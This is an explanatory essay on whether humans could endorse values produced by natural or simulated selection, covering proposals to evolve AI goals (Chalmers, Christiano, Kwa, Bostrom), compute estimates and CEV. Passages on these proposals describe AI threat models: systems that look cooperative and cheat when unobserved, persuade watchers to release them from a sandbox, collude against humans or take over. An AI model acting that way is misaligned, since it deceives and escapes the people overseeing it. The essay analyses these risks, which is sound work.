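# Can humans endorse values produced by evolution or other selection processes?

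## What selection does and what it means to endorse a value

A selection process is any process in which variants pass on their traits and multiply or persist at different rates. Natural selection, the best-known case, produced animals that seek food, warmth and company, and eventually people with opinions about justice and music. Programmers can also run selection on programs or simulated creatures, and some writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether a powerful AI could get its goals that way. Whether humans could endorse goals produced by selection depends partly on what selection does and partly on what it means to endorse a goal.

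Suppose engineers build a simulated world where food is scarce, and let simple creatures breed in it for the equivalent of many millions of years. Some of the creatures eventually evolve the ability to talk, plan and keep promises. They care about their young and their standing among neighbours. They also care intensely about how scents are arranged in the places where they gather, for reasons no human observer fully understands. The engineers can keep the simulation closed, or they can give its inhabitants (or an AI that acts on the inhabitants' values) real power over the outside world, perhaps more than any human will have afterwards. Nobody wrote these values, so before handing over any power, the engineers would want to know how selection shapes what creatures want, and how far they should have to agree with those wants.

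### The three conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce. While these conditions hold, the population changes. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the subject and offers two new formulations.

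For example, suppose a simulation starts with 100 creatures, 10 with a sweet tooth and 90 without. Sweet fruit happens to be nourishing, so each creature with a sweet tooth leaves three offspring and each creature without one leaves two. Parents die after breeding, and offspring inherit their parent's taste.

| Generation | With the sweet tooth | Without it | Share with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 90 | 10% |
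| First | 30 | 180 | 14% |
| Second | 90 | 360 | 20% |
| Third | 270 | 720 | 27% |

The ratio of creatures with a sweet tooth to those without is multiplied by 3/2 each generation, so after enough generations nearly every creature has one. The change stops if any one condition is missing. If every newborn had a 10% chance of a sweet tooth whatever its parent was like, the share would stay at about 10%. The share would also stay the same if both kinds left two offspring, or if all the creatures had the same taste to begin with.

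Both kinds grow in number throughout the example, and neither takes anything from the other. Lewontin makes the same point with two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use, where selection occurs as long as one strain divides faster. Selection also doesn't require genes. Any form of inheritance is enough, including cultural inheritance, so the same reasoning applies to molecules, populations and computer programs.

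Fitness here means a variant's rate of copying or survival, whatever causes it. The rate depends on the setting. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman's group in which RNA molecules copied themselves with the help of an enzyme. When a chemical interfered with copying, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Over 41 minutes, given enough raw material, the mutant would gain on the original more than a thousandfold. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant would gain nothing. High fitness is therefore no sign of merit, and it may not last when the setting changes.

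### What selection rewards and what the creature wants

The creatures in the example spread because of how many offspring they left, but they wanted sweet fruit. The criterion of selection is a fact about a population's history, whereas a want operates in an individual's head (or program) now. An evolved value is a lasting preference that an agent has because selection favoured agents with that preference, or with something linked to it. The preference need not be for copying, or for anything close to copying.

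Hunger is the clearest case. An animal needs calories to survive and breed, and hunger usually makes it seek them. But the need and the feeling are physically different, and an experimenter can produce the feeling without the need. In *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice*, Cassano, Barrile and colleagues (2025) kept mice on 40% of their normal food and offered them saccharin solution, which is sweet but has no calories, for four hours a day. Over several days the underfed mice drank more and more of it, while the intake of fully fed mice stayed low. The team then took well-fed mice and artificially activated their AgRP neurons, a small group of brain cells that drive eating. These mice also drank more saccharin, though they were not short of energy and the drink provided none. The feeding comparison used only five mice per group,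 but the neuron experiment is hard to explain if hunger is just the need for calories.

The timing of AgRP neurons' activity supports the same conclusion. Chen, Essner and colleagues (2019) note in *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* that these cells grow more active as a mouse goes without food, then fall quiet within seconds when it sees or smells some, often before the first bite. The mouse's energy stores have not changed by then. *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation* (2023) reports that the cells stay quiet only if signals from the gut follow, so hunger still tracks calories to some extent. It was a good enough proxy for the need for energy to keep ancestral mice alive.

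Two economic models suggest that longer or better selection would not make creatures want offspring and treat food as a means. Both use a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that an agent's choices can be described as seeking higher numbers. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) considers an animal that can eat or decline to eat. Surviving to reproduce is worth 1 to the animal, failing is worth 0, and the act of eating is worth a further amount *y*. Eating changes the animal's chance of success by Δ, which the animal estimates as δ. The best rule for reproduction is to eat whenever Δ is above zero, but the animal eats whenever *y* + δ is above zero.

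The animal would do best with *y* = 0, caring about reproductive success alone, if its estimates were perfect, but they are not. Suppose that eating now would raise its chances by 5 percentage points, because a famine is likelier than it looks, but that after some plentiful years the animal estimates a loss of 2 points. It would skip the meal with *y* = 0, but with *y* = 0.04 the sum is 0.02, so it eats. A liking for food itself also leads to some bad meals, and selection settles *y* where these mistakes balance those of wrongly skipping meals. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that better knowledge is harder to evolve than a stronger or weaker desire. Mutation can easily turn a sexual urge up or down, but it is vastly more difficult to produce an animal that knows that a random sexual encounter leads to a birth about 2% of the time.

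Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, reach a similar result from a different division of knowledge. In their model, the information that food is good for survival comes from past generations, and the individual can see where the food is today. The best utility function is then the number of offspring plus a separate term for the action itself, and a creature with that function will give up some expected offspring for more food. So on both accounts, what a creature wants differs from the criterion it was selected by, even when selection has worked perfectly. The engineers therefore could not read what their creatures care about from the rule that determined which ones survived, and would have to examine the creatures themselves.

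A utility function describes an animal's choices, but the animal need not have one inside it. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, defines values as systematic preferences and describes an organism as a stack of partly independent selectors. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Pain, fear and, in humans, social norms help with other problems in a similar way. Heylighen denies that anything combines these into a single number. Despite this objection, the economists' models can still explain why a liking for food exists at all, but they are less successful as descriptions of a mind.

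### Who or what does the selecting

In natural selection, whatever leads to more copies in a given place becomes more common there, without anyone choosing it. When people breed animals or plants, a person decides which individuals reproduce, so fitness depends on meeting the breeder's preferences. The breeder can select only on traits they can observe. Someone who wants gentle dogs might keep the puppies that approach a stranger's hand without growling. That behaviour is a proxy, a measurable trait that selection acts on in place of the thing the selector cares about. Some of the puppies that pass will be gentle, but others will be bold, greedy or slow to growl, so the breeder unintentionally selects for those traits too.

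Simulated evolution can resemble either breeding or natural selection. A programmer may score each program on a task and copy the best, which is breeding done very fast. Or the programmer may write the physics of a small world and let its inhabitants live or die. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, finds the scored version hard to classify because the programs persist or vanish, as organisms do, but people chose the problem a program must solve to persist.

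Most AI today comes from a different procedure, gradient-based training. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. During training, a formula scores the output, and calculus gives the direction in which a slight change to each weight would improve the score. The computer adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats the process many times. Like selection, this procedure scores behaviour and keeps what scores well, and nobody writes the resulting dispositions by hand. But it changes a single network rather than a population whose members reproduce and compete, and it calculates each change, whereas mutations are random. By the three conditions, then, it is not strictly selection, and Menezes calls it adaptation without evolution.

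It is unclear how much this difference matters. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied a method that changes a network's weights at random and accepts or rejects each change according to the score. They proved that when the mutations are very small, this method is equivalent to gradient descent (the step-by-step procedure just described) with random noise added. The noise cancels when averaged over many independent runs, so the average matches ordinary gradient descent. In simulations, they also found the correspondence for mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks. The random origin of mutations is therefore not what sets evolution apart. But the result does not cover the effects of creatures living among other creatures, such as competition, cooperation and a selection criterion that shifts as the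 neighbours change, and a good part of human morality concerns these effects.

Heylighen instead emphasizes that organisms descend from ancestors that survived, while people keep the AI systems that are useful to them. Heylighen infers from this contrast that language models have no drive of their own towards survival or dominance. The contrast is fair, but the inference is hasty. Selection for offspring did not give mice a desire for offspring, and training for usefulness may likewise produce something other than a wish to be useful. We cannot tell what it produces from the selection criterion alone.

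### Three standards of endorsement

The most demanding standard the engineers could set is sameness of values, meaning that the creatures would choose the outcomes humans would choose. The scent-lovers fail it, since no human would devote a continent to arrangements of smells. Another problem with the standard is that it treats human preferences as the target. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that AI should match human preferences at all, and point out that sociopaths and sadists have preferences too.

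People reflectively endorse a value if they still approve of it after learning where it came from and what acting on it leads to. They need not hold the value themselves. Someone might study the scent gardens for years, learn that they began as a way of marking safe nesting sites, see that they harm nobody and give meaning to their makers' lives, and be glad they exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal to have an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer. It also relies on reflection, but to find out what humans want rather than to judge what others want.

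The loosest standard is acceptance of a successor over a stated alternative. One example is Paul Christiano's "good successor", an AI that it would be reasonable to hand the future to even if it was not built to do what humans want. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, uses the same kind of comparison to defend a handover to AIs that pursue the good. It argues that the future is likely to be far from ideal by default, so a handover only has to beat what would otherwise happen. Endorsement by this standard depends on the alternative. People who would accept the scent-lovers over human extinction might refuse them if the other option were fifty more years of careful thought.

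These standards run from strict to loose in how closely the agent has to resemble humans, but a value can pass the first and still fail a later one. Suppose the simulated creatures have exactly the human weakness for rich food. Samuelson and Swinkels describe a diner who orders the steak but would have been happier never to have entered the restaurant. In their model, a pull that grows stronger when the food is in sight can serve reproduction better than a steady liking, so the conflict is not a malfunction. A creature that orders the steak chooses as the human diner does, so in this respect it passes the test of sameness. The value fails the second test because the diner, on reflection, would rather be rid of the pull. It passes the third because hardly anyone would prefer extinction to a world run by creatures who overeat.

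Reflection can also lead someone to endorse a desire while rejecting its harmful effects. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky traces the taste for sugar and fat to ancestors who were short of calories. Knowing this origin doesn't change Yudkowsky's view that chocolate tastes good. Yudkowsky wishes only that it were less harmful, and would accept a change to either the chocolate or human biochemistry.

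Approving of a value is also different from approving of the process that produced it. Parental love evolved through starvation, disease and predation that no decent person would deliberately cause, yet few parents value it less for that reason. The engineers might admire the creatures' kindness and still decide that running the simulation was terrible, because so many creatures suffered and died in it. A painless and fair process could also produce agents with horrible aims.

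Concern for an agent's welfare is also different from approval of what it wants. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Christiano's idea, distinguishes AIs whose preferences fit human values from AIs that can suffer and so have a claim on human concern. An agent can be either without being the other. If the scent-lovers can feel pain, the engineers have a reason not to torment them or switch them off carelessly, even if their plans for the outside world are appalling. Similarly, people owe a captive tiger food and relief from pain without owing it the freedom to roam the town.

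## Proposals to obtain an AI's goals by simulating evolution

Several writers have seriously proposed obtaining an AI's goals by simulating evolution, because this seems to avoid the need to specify human values exactly, which nobody knows how to do. Evolution produced creatures who care about one another without any such specification, so a simulated evolution might do the same. In the earliest versions, people act as breeders and decide which behaviour the simulation rewards.

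### Selecting for good behaviour

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a proposal called evolved morality, in which a program breeds AIs and keeps those that are both the most intelligent and the most moral in each generation. This requires someone to score how moral each AI is. A scheme posted on an online forum tries to build the scoring into the simulated world instead. Many AI agents compete for resources, which they need to improve themselves. The designers set up the world so that an agent can succeed only by cooperating with equally or less intelligent agents, and they fill the next world with copies of the winners. After enough rounds, the survivors should value other minds and continue to value them as they rewrite their own code.

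People who replied to the scheme pointed out that defining cooperation soundly might be no easier than defining human values, the step the designers hoped to skip. A clever enough agent might also take over the game before its designers judged it ready.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's main objection applies even if the scoring is sound. An AI bred on tests will behave well in the tests, but the process behind that behaviour may be nothing like the one in a person who behaves the same way. In an example they take from Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, an AI has learned that it is no crime to kill someone painlessly, for a good purpose, if that person would die within a microsecond anyway. The rule looks harmless to people, who cannot change how long a microsecond lasts, but an AI that could redefine its units of time might apply the rule to anyone.

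Sotala and Yampolskiy also review the work of J. Storrs Hall, who hoped that competition among AIs would select for traits that might also make them treat humans well. His candidates include guaranteed honesty, long planning horizons and even self-interest, since an AI with no interests is hard to punish. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that an AI does better by looking cooperative and cheating when nobody can tell. Reciprocity also works best between parties of similar power, so a society of AIs could be fair to its own members and still exploit humans together.

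The philosopher David Chalmers, in a talk reported by The New Atlantis, called simulated evolution the most plausible route to AI above the human level. In a 2010 paper, he worried about the values of such systems, because creatures that evolved by maximising their own reproduction are not especially likely to defer to another species. He suggested selecting for certain kinds of action and keeping the creatures in a virtual world until people had studied them. He conceded that no such world can be sealed, because watching it lets information out and a superintelligence that understood its watchers could persuade them to release it.

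A critic of Chalmers, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argued that he had blurred the distinction between natural and artificial selection. The criticism is fair, and the distinction matters because when selection is left to the simulated world, nobody chooses the resulting values, and the engineers must decide afterwards whether they can accept them.

### Christiano's successor test

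In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to make that decision. He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want, and he asks which unaligned AIs people should be happy to hand the universe to. His test compares giving the AI control of the world with taking a gamble that has a 10% chance of human extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. If he would rather give the AI control, he considers it a good successor.

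This test is stricter than it sounds. If extinction has a value of 0 and a future with aligned AI has a value of 1, the gamble is worth 0.9. A successor passes only if handing over is worth more than nine-tenths of what an aligned AI would achieve. More generally, if the chance of getting an aligned AI is *p* and the successor's future is worth *v*, handing over makes sense when *v* is greater than *p*. The decision therefore depends on how likely people think an aligned AI is, as well as on what the creatures are like.

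Christiano roughly guessed that AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover 25% of the expected value that people lose by building unaligned AI. He added that more thought could move the figure to 0% or above 90%. At 25%, a typical unaligned AI fails his test by a wide margin. He finds it as realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo pursuing some strange equivalent of profit as to picture, as optimists do, our automated children spreading through the universe and making their own strange art.

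Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs would be fit to take over from us, and his argument starts from the golden rule. He would be reluctant to see Earth mistreat the people of Alpha Centauri, for reasons similar to those he would have for objecting to one country mistreating another. If alignment is hard, our relation to an unaligned AI may resemble our relation to aliens, except that we got here first and hold all the power. A good neighbour in that position might hand over control rather than run a serious risk of extinction. Christiano finds this argument most convincing for an AI with the same kind of history as ours, and simulating evolution is one way to make such an AI.

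### Trading places with a simulated civilisation

The plan is to simulate Earth, waiting or restarting until evolution produces a civilisation. When that civilisation is slightly less mature than ours, we would show it the real world and give it control. Its members would run on computers at perhaps a thousand times our speed, so they would soon overtake us. They would also be in a better position to build AI safely, because their AI would not think much faster than they did.

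If every civilisation followed this plan, each would give up its home to creatures it had simulated and get a new home from whoever was simulating it. Christiano thinks this would be much better for everyone than a 10% risk of extinction. But some civilisations would accept a new home and keep the old one too, so generous civilisations would lose out to selfish ones. Christiano therefore proposes that the simulators test whether their creatures would let a simulated civilisation take over rather than risk extinction, and release only those that would. If a tenth of civilisations are willing, the simulators need about ten attempts.

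Even a selfish civilisation has some reason to be nice, because when it decides whether to hand over control, it cannot easily tell whether it is running the simulation or being tested inside one. If it is being tested, it gets out by being willing to hand over control.

In the discussion that followed, one critic objected that niceness, defined this way, is recursive. A civilisation that would hand control to anyone is a bad choice, because releasing it amounts to releasing a random civilisation. The simulators therefore have to know whom their creatures would hand control to, whom those recipients would hand control to, and so on. Christiano replied that the simulators could release a civilisation with a probability equal to their estimate of the chance that it would run the same scheme. If the creatures came up with a cleverer scheme, the simulators could judge it when they saw it.

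The same critic objected that the plan would only ever pass control to smaller civilisations, because a fully simulated civilisation uses less computing power than its makers have, and any simulation it runs uses less again. To avoid this, the simulators would have to predict what the creatures would do in situations that take too much computing power to simulate. The critic thought that predicting an alien society might be about as hard as alignment. Christiano answered that the simulators can fake the result of a huge computation, because simulating someone who merely believes they have seen the result takes about as much computing power as simulating any other person. The simulators could also rerun the creatures under many conditions and recruit some of them to explain the rest.

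Faking results addresses the cost well but the prediction less well. A fake result is useful only if the creatures would react to it as they would to a real one, and the simulators need a good understanding of alien science and politics to produce such a fake. Niceness is also a proxy, like a puppy's approach to a stranger's hand. The simulators can learn from it that a civilisation would give up its world under certain conditions, but very little about what it would do with ours. The scent-lovers might pass the test perfectly. Christiano notes that the argument depends on whether a civilisation can look nice and then defect.

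He calls the whole plan implausible. Even if people knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, he would still strongly prefer an aligned one. With an aligned AI, people can keep thinking about what they want and hand over control later if that seems right. Once they have handed over control to anyone else, they cannot change their minds.

### Kwa's plan to reproduce only what matters

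In 2022, Thomas Kwa proposed identifying the features of human history that matter for values and reproducing only those in a simulation, though he gave the proposal less than a 20% chance of being a good idea. It is meant for people who think that alignment may be intractable but that an intelligent species with a history like ours would probably have decent values. Kwa would reproduce only some features because we lack the computing power and the records of the past to simulate human evolution exactly and get humans.

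Kwa's possible examples of these features include genes that determine the structure of the brain, the ability to find out what others are thinking by questioning them, and pair bonds, which make romantic love possible. He takes seriously the possibility that fewer than 100 such features would be enough to get half the value of humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. The designers build a training process that includes these features and as few others as possible. In the last few generations before the creatures surpass humans, they breed them for wide sympathies, a willingness to cooperate with other species and caution about building dangerous AI. Kwa hopes that this breeding could apply as much selection as turned wolves into dogs.

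A successor worth 0.5 fails Christiano's test, which requires 0.9. But someone who puts the chance of alignment below 50% should prefer a plan that is certain to produce such a successor. If the plan had only a 10% chance of producing one and otherwise produced nothing of worth, it would be worth 0.05. Only someone who gave alignment less than a 5% chance should then prefer it, which is why Kwa addresses pessimists.

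Kwa expects the plan to be uncompetitive. Developers might accept it if it took three times as much computing power as an ordinary unaligned AI, but probably not if it took a thousand times as much. Designers could reduce the computing power needed by dropping features of evolution, but each one they drop might turn out to be essential. One commenter said that if designers replace evolution with gradient-based training, DNA with something simpler and the ancestral environment with a video game, they are just training a network to do things that seem nice and hoping for the best.

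Another commenter thought the plan could succeed only by a very low standard, roughly that of a violent, unstable human raised on another planet. The commenter was fairly optimistic that ordinary alignment could meet that standard too. Kwa would presumably say that half the value of human volition is much better than that, so the disagreement is about how reliably evolution produces decent creatures.

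### A fragile product from a robust process

Yudkowsky defended the thesis that value is fragile, meaning that leaving out one part of human values can destroy most of the worth of the result. For example, a future with everything people want except novelty might be a single pleasant afternoon repeated forever. This seems to count against any plan that accepts approximate values. Kwa replies that the list of human values may be fragile even if the process that produced them is not. Evolution with a small change might still produce creatures with all the important values, even if a small change to the list itself could be ruinous.

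These two claims are compatible. Pi with its second digit changed is useless for measuring circles, but people get the same digits whether they calculate pi with polygons or with infinite series. A lottery machine also produces an exact number, but the next draw produces a different one. Kwa needs separate runs of evolution to produce the same result, as calculations of pi do, at least for the values that matter most.

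Evolution may well produce some values reliably. A commenter on Kwa's plan expected dislike of betrayal, and something like the golden rule, to emerge wherever many agents deal with each other repeatedly and can all gain from it, but doubted that even a good simulation of evolution would reliably produce the human idea of beauty. If evolution reliably produces fairness but only sometimes produces a taste for beauty or novelty, Kwa has a problem, because on a strong reading of the fragility thesis most of the value is still lost. He accepts this, and says that his plan fits only a weak version of the thesis, which holds that a few simple rules cannot sum up what humans want. If no short program could generate human values, a program that simulates evolution with 100 chosen features could not do it either.

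Our own existence is poor evidence that the process is robust. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) explain in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that even if intelligent life evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life, every intelligent species would still find that it had evolved on its own planet, because nobody would be on the others to notice the failure. Similarly, any species that reflects on what it cares about will find that its history led to exactly those concerns, however unlikely they were.

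There is also some evidence of variation among people. One of Kwa's critics asked what would happen if humanity had to decide whether simulated minds matter morally. Wrongly deciding that they don't could leave vast numbers of them living miserable lives as characters in violent games, while wrongly deciding that they do could lead to humanity being replaced by worthless computers. Members of the same forum hold both views, despite sharing a species history and much of their culture. The answer made no difference to our ancestors' lives, so selection could not have settled it. Answers to such questions could determine what happens to most of the universe, and there is little reason to expect that rerunning evolution would reproduce ours.

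Samuelson and Swinkels's model of appetite supports the same conclusion on a smaller scale, since a slightly more predictable world would produce a slightly weaker liking for food. That changes the strength of a value rather than its kind, and Kwa could treat the difference as unimportant.

Some people expect much more convergence than Kwa does. In the comments on *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"*, a summary of the 2010 paper, one user suggested that the extrapolated wishes of all evolved agents would agree, but gave this a low probability. Another asked why two agents that evolved under different fitness criteria would want the same thing, and nobody in the exchange had a good answer. Kwa's claim is coherent and may be true of cooperation, but little evidence so far supports it for other human values.

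### Humans, aliens and misaligned AI

In 2022, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ranked possible futures. In their ranking, the best future is one where a friendly superintelligence helps humanity work out and achieve what it wants. Next is one where humans never build one, then one where a randomly chosen alien species gets its own extrapolated volition, and last is one with a misaligned superintelligence. Soares and Bensinger expect a large drop in value at every step, and think the step from unaided humans to aliens loses orders of magnitude. The estimates are guesses by Soares, who describes the numbers as rough and unstable.

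Soares does not assume in this ranking that only human tastes count. He hopes to meet aliens who broaden our ideas of what is good, and would give a strange but friendly civilisation a place in the universe even if it cared nothing for us. He judges outcomes by this broad-minded standard, which he regards as a human value that other species may lack. The scent-lovers could do well by that standard and still fail to achieve most of what is possible. His low opinion of alien futures is therefore about what humans would endorse on reflection, and the scent-lovers would not rank higher merely by being harmless and interesting.

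Soares agrees with Kwa and Christiano that evolved creatures would probably be better than the misaligned AI he expects from current methods. Similar processes shaped them and us, so they are more likely to care about something we recognise. But more overlap in values can also make things worse, since a creature that cares about conscious experience can produce terrible experiences as well as good ones. *The Selfish Machine* points out that natural selection is ruthlessly competitive, so aliens that have not outgrown their origins may share our selfishness and desire for dominance. Soares guesses that most evolved aliens would still be better than an empty universe, and that sadistic ones are fairly rare.

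Soares still does not support simulating evolution. If developers put many AIs in a pen together and rewarded them for proliferating, he expects that the winners would still kill everyone, and that the result would bring almost no progress towards a future as good as an average alien's. Natural selection had to pass everything about an animal through a small genome, which then grew a brain. Our ancestors also lived in societies, and according to Soares, their kindness depended on a particular mix of social life, limited reasoning and too little time for selection to reduce their sympathies. Programs in a pen would have little in common with our ancestors except the reward for proliferating. Their architecture would be different, and the designers would get many details of the pen wrong without knowing which ones mattered.

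Kwa's list of features is meant to address this worry, so the argument depends on whether anyone could write the list. Even a perfect list might not be enough by Soares's estimate. If an alien future is worth less than a hundredth of an aligned one, then *v* is below 0.01, and it makes sense to hand over control only if the chance of alignment is below *v*.

### Following the lead of aliens

*Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) considers how an AI might draw on the values of alien civilisations without simulating any. The AI would be told to act as it believes alien superintelligences would instruct it to if they saw a message describing its situation. Without sending any message, the AI works out what the aliens would probably say, and some of them might care enough about creatures like us to say something helpful. Bostrom offers this as a fallback in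 case nobody learns in time how to implement humanity's extrapolated volition.

A later version relies on trade. The AI is made to want something that aliens can make with very few resources, such as a particular data file, and in return it gives them some influence over what it does. They never communicate, and each side acts on its prediction of the other. In Bostrom's example, the AI controls 10¹¹ galaxies and mainly wants paperclips, but its utility rises by 10% if every alien superintelligence makes the file. Each additional 1% of them that makes the file therefore adds 0.1% to its utility, so the AI would give up as many as 10⁸ galaxies for it. (Bostrom's figure is 10⁹, ten times what his formula gives.) Suppose that aliens capture 1% of this, that 1% of them care about humans at all, and that this concern gets 1% of the weight in their decisions. Humans would still get about a hundred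 galaxies.

The example shows that a little goodwill might be enough to keep humans alive and comfortable, but someone who cares about what happens to the other galaxies will be much less satisfied. Bostrom also suggests listening only to aliens with a promising origin. He supposes, as an illustration, that superintelligences that began as copies of brains are friendlier to humans than ones created with genetic algorithms (programs that breed other programs), and describes a filter that would reject those created with genetic algorithms. He does not endorse this supposition, but it is the opposite of the hope behind Christiano's and Kwa's plans.

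### The cost of rerunning evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing power needed to simulate the nervous systems in our evolutionary past. There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world, and if each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, they have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. A very simple model of one neuron takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations per second, so simulating all of them in real time would take 10²⁸ operations per second. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster, at 10³⁷ operations per second.

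Other models of the neuron give different estimates, and the paper's full range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The least computationally demanding models it lists require about 10³⁴, so the low end looks too low. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶, and the authors thought that another century of steady hardware progress would not close the gap.

Later estimates usually give a total number of operations. Ajeya Cotra's report on forecasting AI from biological comparisons arrived at 10⁴¹, also by counting neurons. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, instead started with the energy the Earth has received from the Sun and asked how much computation that energy could have supported if living things used energy as efficiently as a human brain or body does.

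| Estimate | Basis | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, converted to a total | All neurons over a billion years | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Cotra | All neurons since the first animals that had them | 10⁴¹ |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Sunlight, used as efficiently as by a human brain | At most 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Sunlight, used as efficiently as by a human body | At most 2 × 10⁴⁰ |

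All of these leave out the world around the animals. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (Sempere, 2022) objects that the environment needs simulating too, and quotes Alex Guzey's remark that nobody can know how to make the neurons fire without computing what the animals encounter. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to quantify this and found it hard to make progress. One reply to Sempere was that the animals only need a convincing picture of their surroundings, which one graphics card per human-sized animal might provide.

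The calculations may also greatly overstate how much computation is needed. Evolution did not select specifically for intelligence, and much of it involved other things, such as the competition between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom say that removing this inefficiency could reduce the computation by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which. They expect an artificial environment designed to promote reasoning to work better than a copy of nature.

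Leaving out parts of evolution that seem wasteful is reasonable if the aim is to produce intelligence, but those parts may have shaped our values. Parasites, for example, have no obvious connection to abstract reasoning, yet they may have a lot to do with disgust and perhaps with how people treat strangers. Until we know which features matter, a simulation that uses less computation by omitting some of them is likely to produce intelligence without some of the values.

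Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 review by John Crox, which found that Cotra and Tom Davidson had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Faster growth brings a simulation closer, but it does little to solve Kwa's competitiveness problem, because ordinary training gets cheaper as well.

### The creatures inside the simulation

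Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. If even a small fraction of their simulated counterparts could suffer, a faithful rerun of evolution would involve more suffering than all of human history. Christiano's plan would multiply this suffering, because it restarts evolution whenever no civilisation appears and needs about ten civilisations if only one in ten is nice. The simulated civilisations would also have to be deceived, because the test works only if they believe they evolved naturally.

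Simulated animals may or may not feel anything. Soares thinks it quite possible that many intelligent aliens have no experiences, and a simple program that models an insect may have none either. But pain is widespread among animals and seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour. It could also evolve in a simulation that rewards creatures for avoiding injury, even if no one intended it to.

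The designers could try to leave pain out. They could reduce the number of victims by starting from creatures with fairly developed minds, or by testing small groups instead of whole populations, as Christiano suggests for other reasons. But these measures could also make the resulting goals worse. If people care about the suffering of others partly because they have suffered themselves, then pain belongs on Kwa's list of features that matter, and a painless simulation might produce intelligent creatures that don't understand why anyone should be spared pain.

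Chalmers argues that if the inhabitants of a civilisation that fails the test are conscious, switching off their world would be a form of genocide. He would allow the simulators to slow it down while they work on something else. The inhabitants would notice no difference, since their thoughts would slow down along with everything around them. However, someone would still have to keep the computers running.

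## Deriving an AI's goals from extrapolated human volition instead

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would derive an AI's goals from people who already exist, so nobody would have to breed a new civilisation and judge its character. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the goal for a superintelligence whose builders already know how to make a self-improving AI keep the goal they give it. The builders would also need a framework for such goals that does not automatically wipe out the human species. Yudkowsky considered designing this framework the hardest part, and the paper does not explain how to do it.

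### What a person would want

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B. To act on Fred's volition, an AI has to predict what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

CEV makes the same kind of prediction for everyone alive, about much harder questions. The AI builds a model of each person's mind and changes the model, not the person. It gives the model more knowledge and lets it think faster and better. For example, someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might find a simpler way after another week's thought. The AI also moves the model towards the kind of person the original wishes to be. It lets the models grow up together, because people become kinder partly by living and arguing with others, and a mind extrapolated alone would become a different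 person. If Fred would not want one of his desires to count, the AI leaves it out.

The predictions are uncertain, so the AI has to keep track of their "spread," "muddle" and "distance." A person's volition has spread when they might end up wanting any of several things. It has muddle when it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Its distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. At a short distance, people would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance they would need a long education first, and at a long distance they would find their own volition incomprehensible.

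In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI predicts that this hope would grow stronger over the years, even after Fred gave up the myths that inspired it. When the AI reduces the hatred in its model of Fred, the modeled Fred is horrified by the plan. Fred's extrapolated volition is therefore for Steve to live, although the present Fred wants him dead. The distance between Fred's present and extrapolated volitions is medium, because today's Fred would not agree.

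Knowing more about Steve might have changed nothing here. The result depends on Fred's wish to hate less. If he had been proud of his hatred, the same procedure might have left his plan unchanged.

### Where people's wishes agree and conflict

Even if Fred were proud of his hatred, he would probably not get his way, because the extrapolated wishes of Steve and nearly everyone else would oppose the murder. The AI acts only on coherent wishes, which many extrapolated people firmly share and few strongly oppose. This differs from a majority vote because, in Yudkowsky's example, a strong and clear preference among 10% of humanity might cancel a minor, muddled one among 60%.

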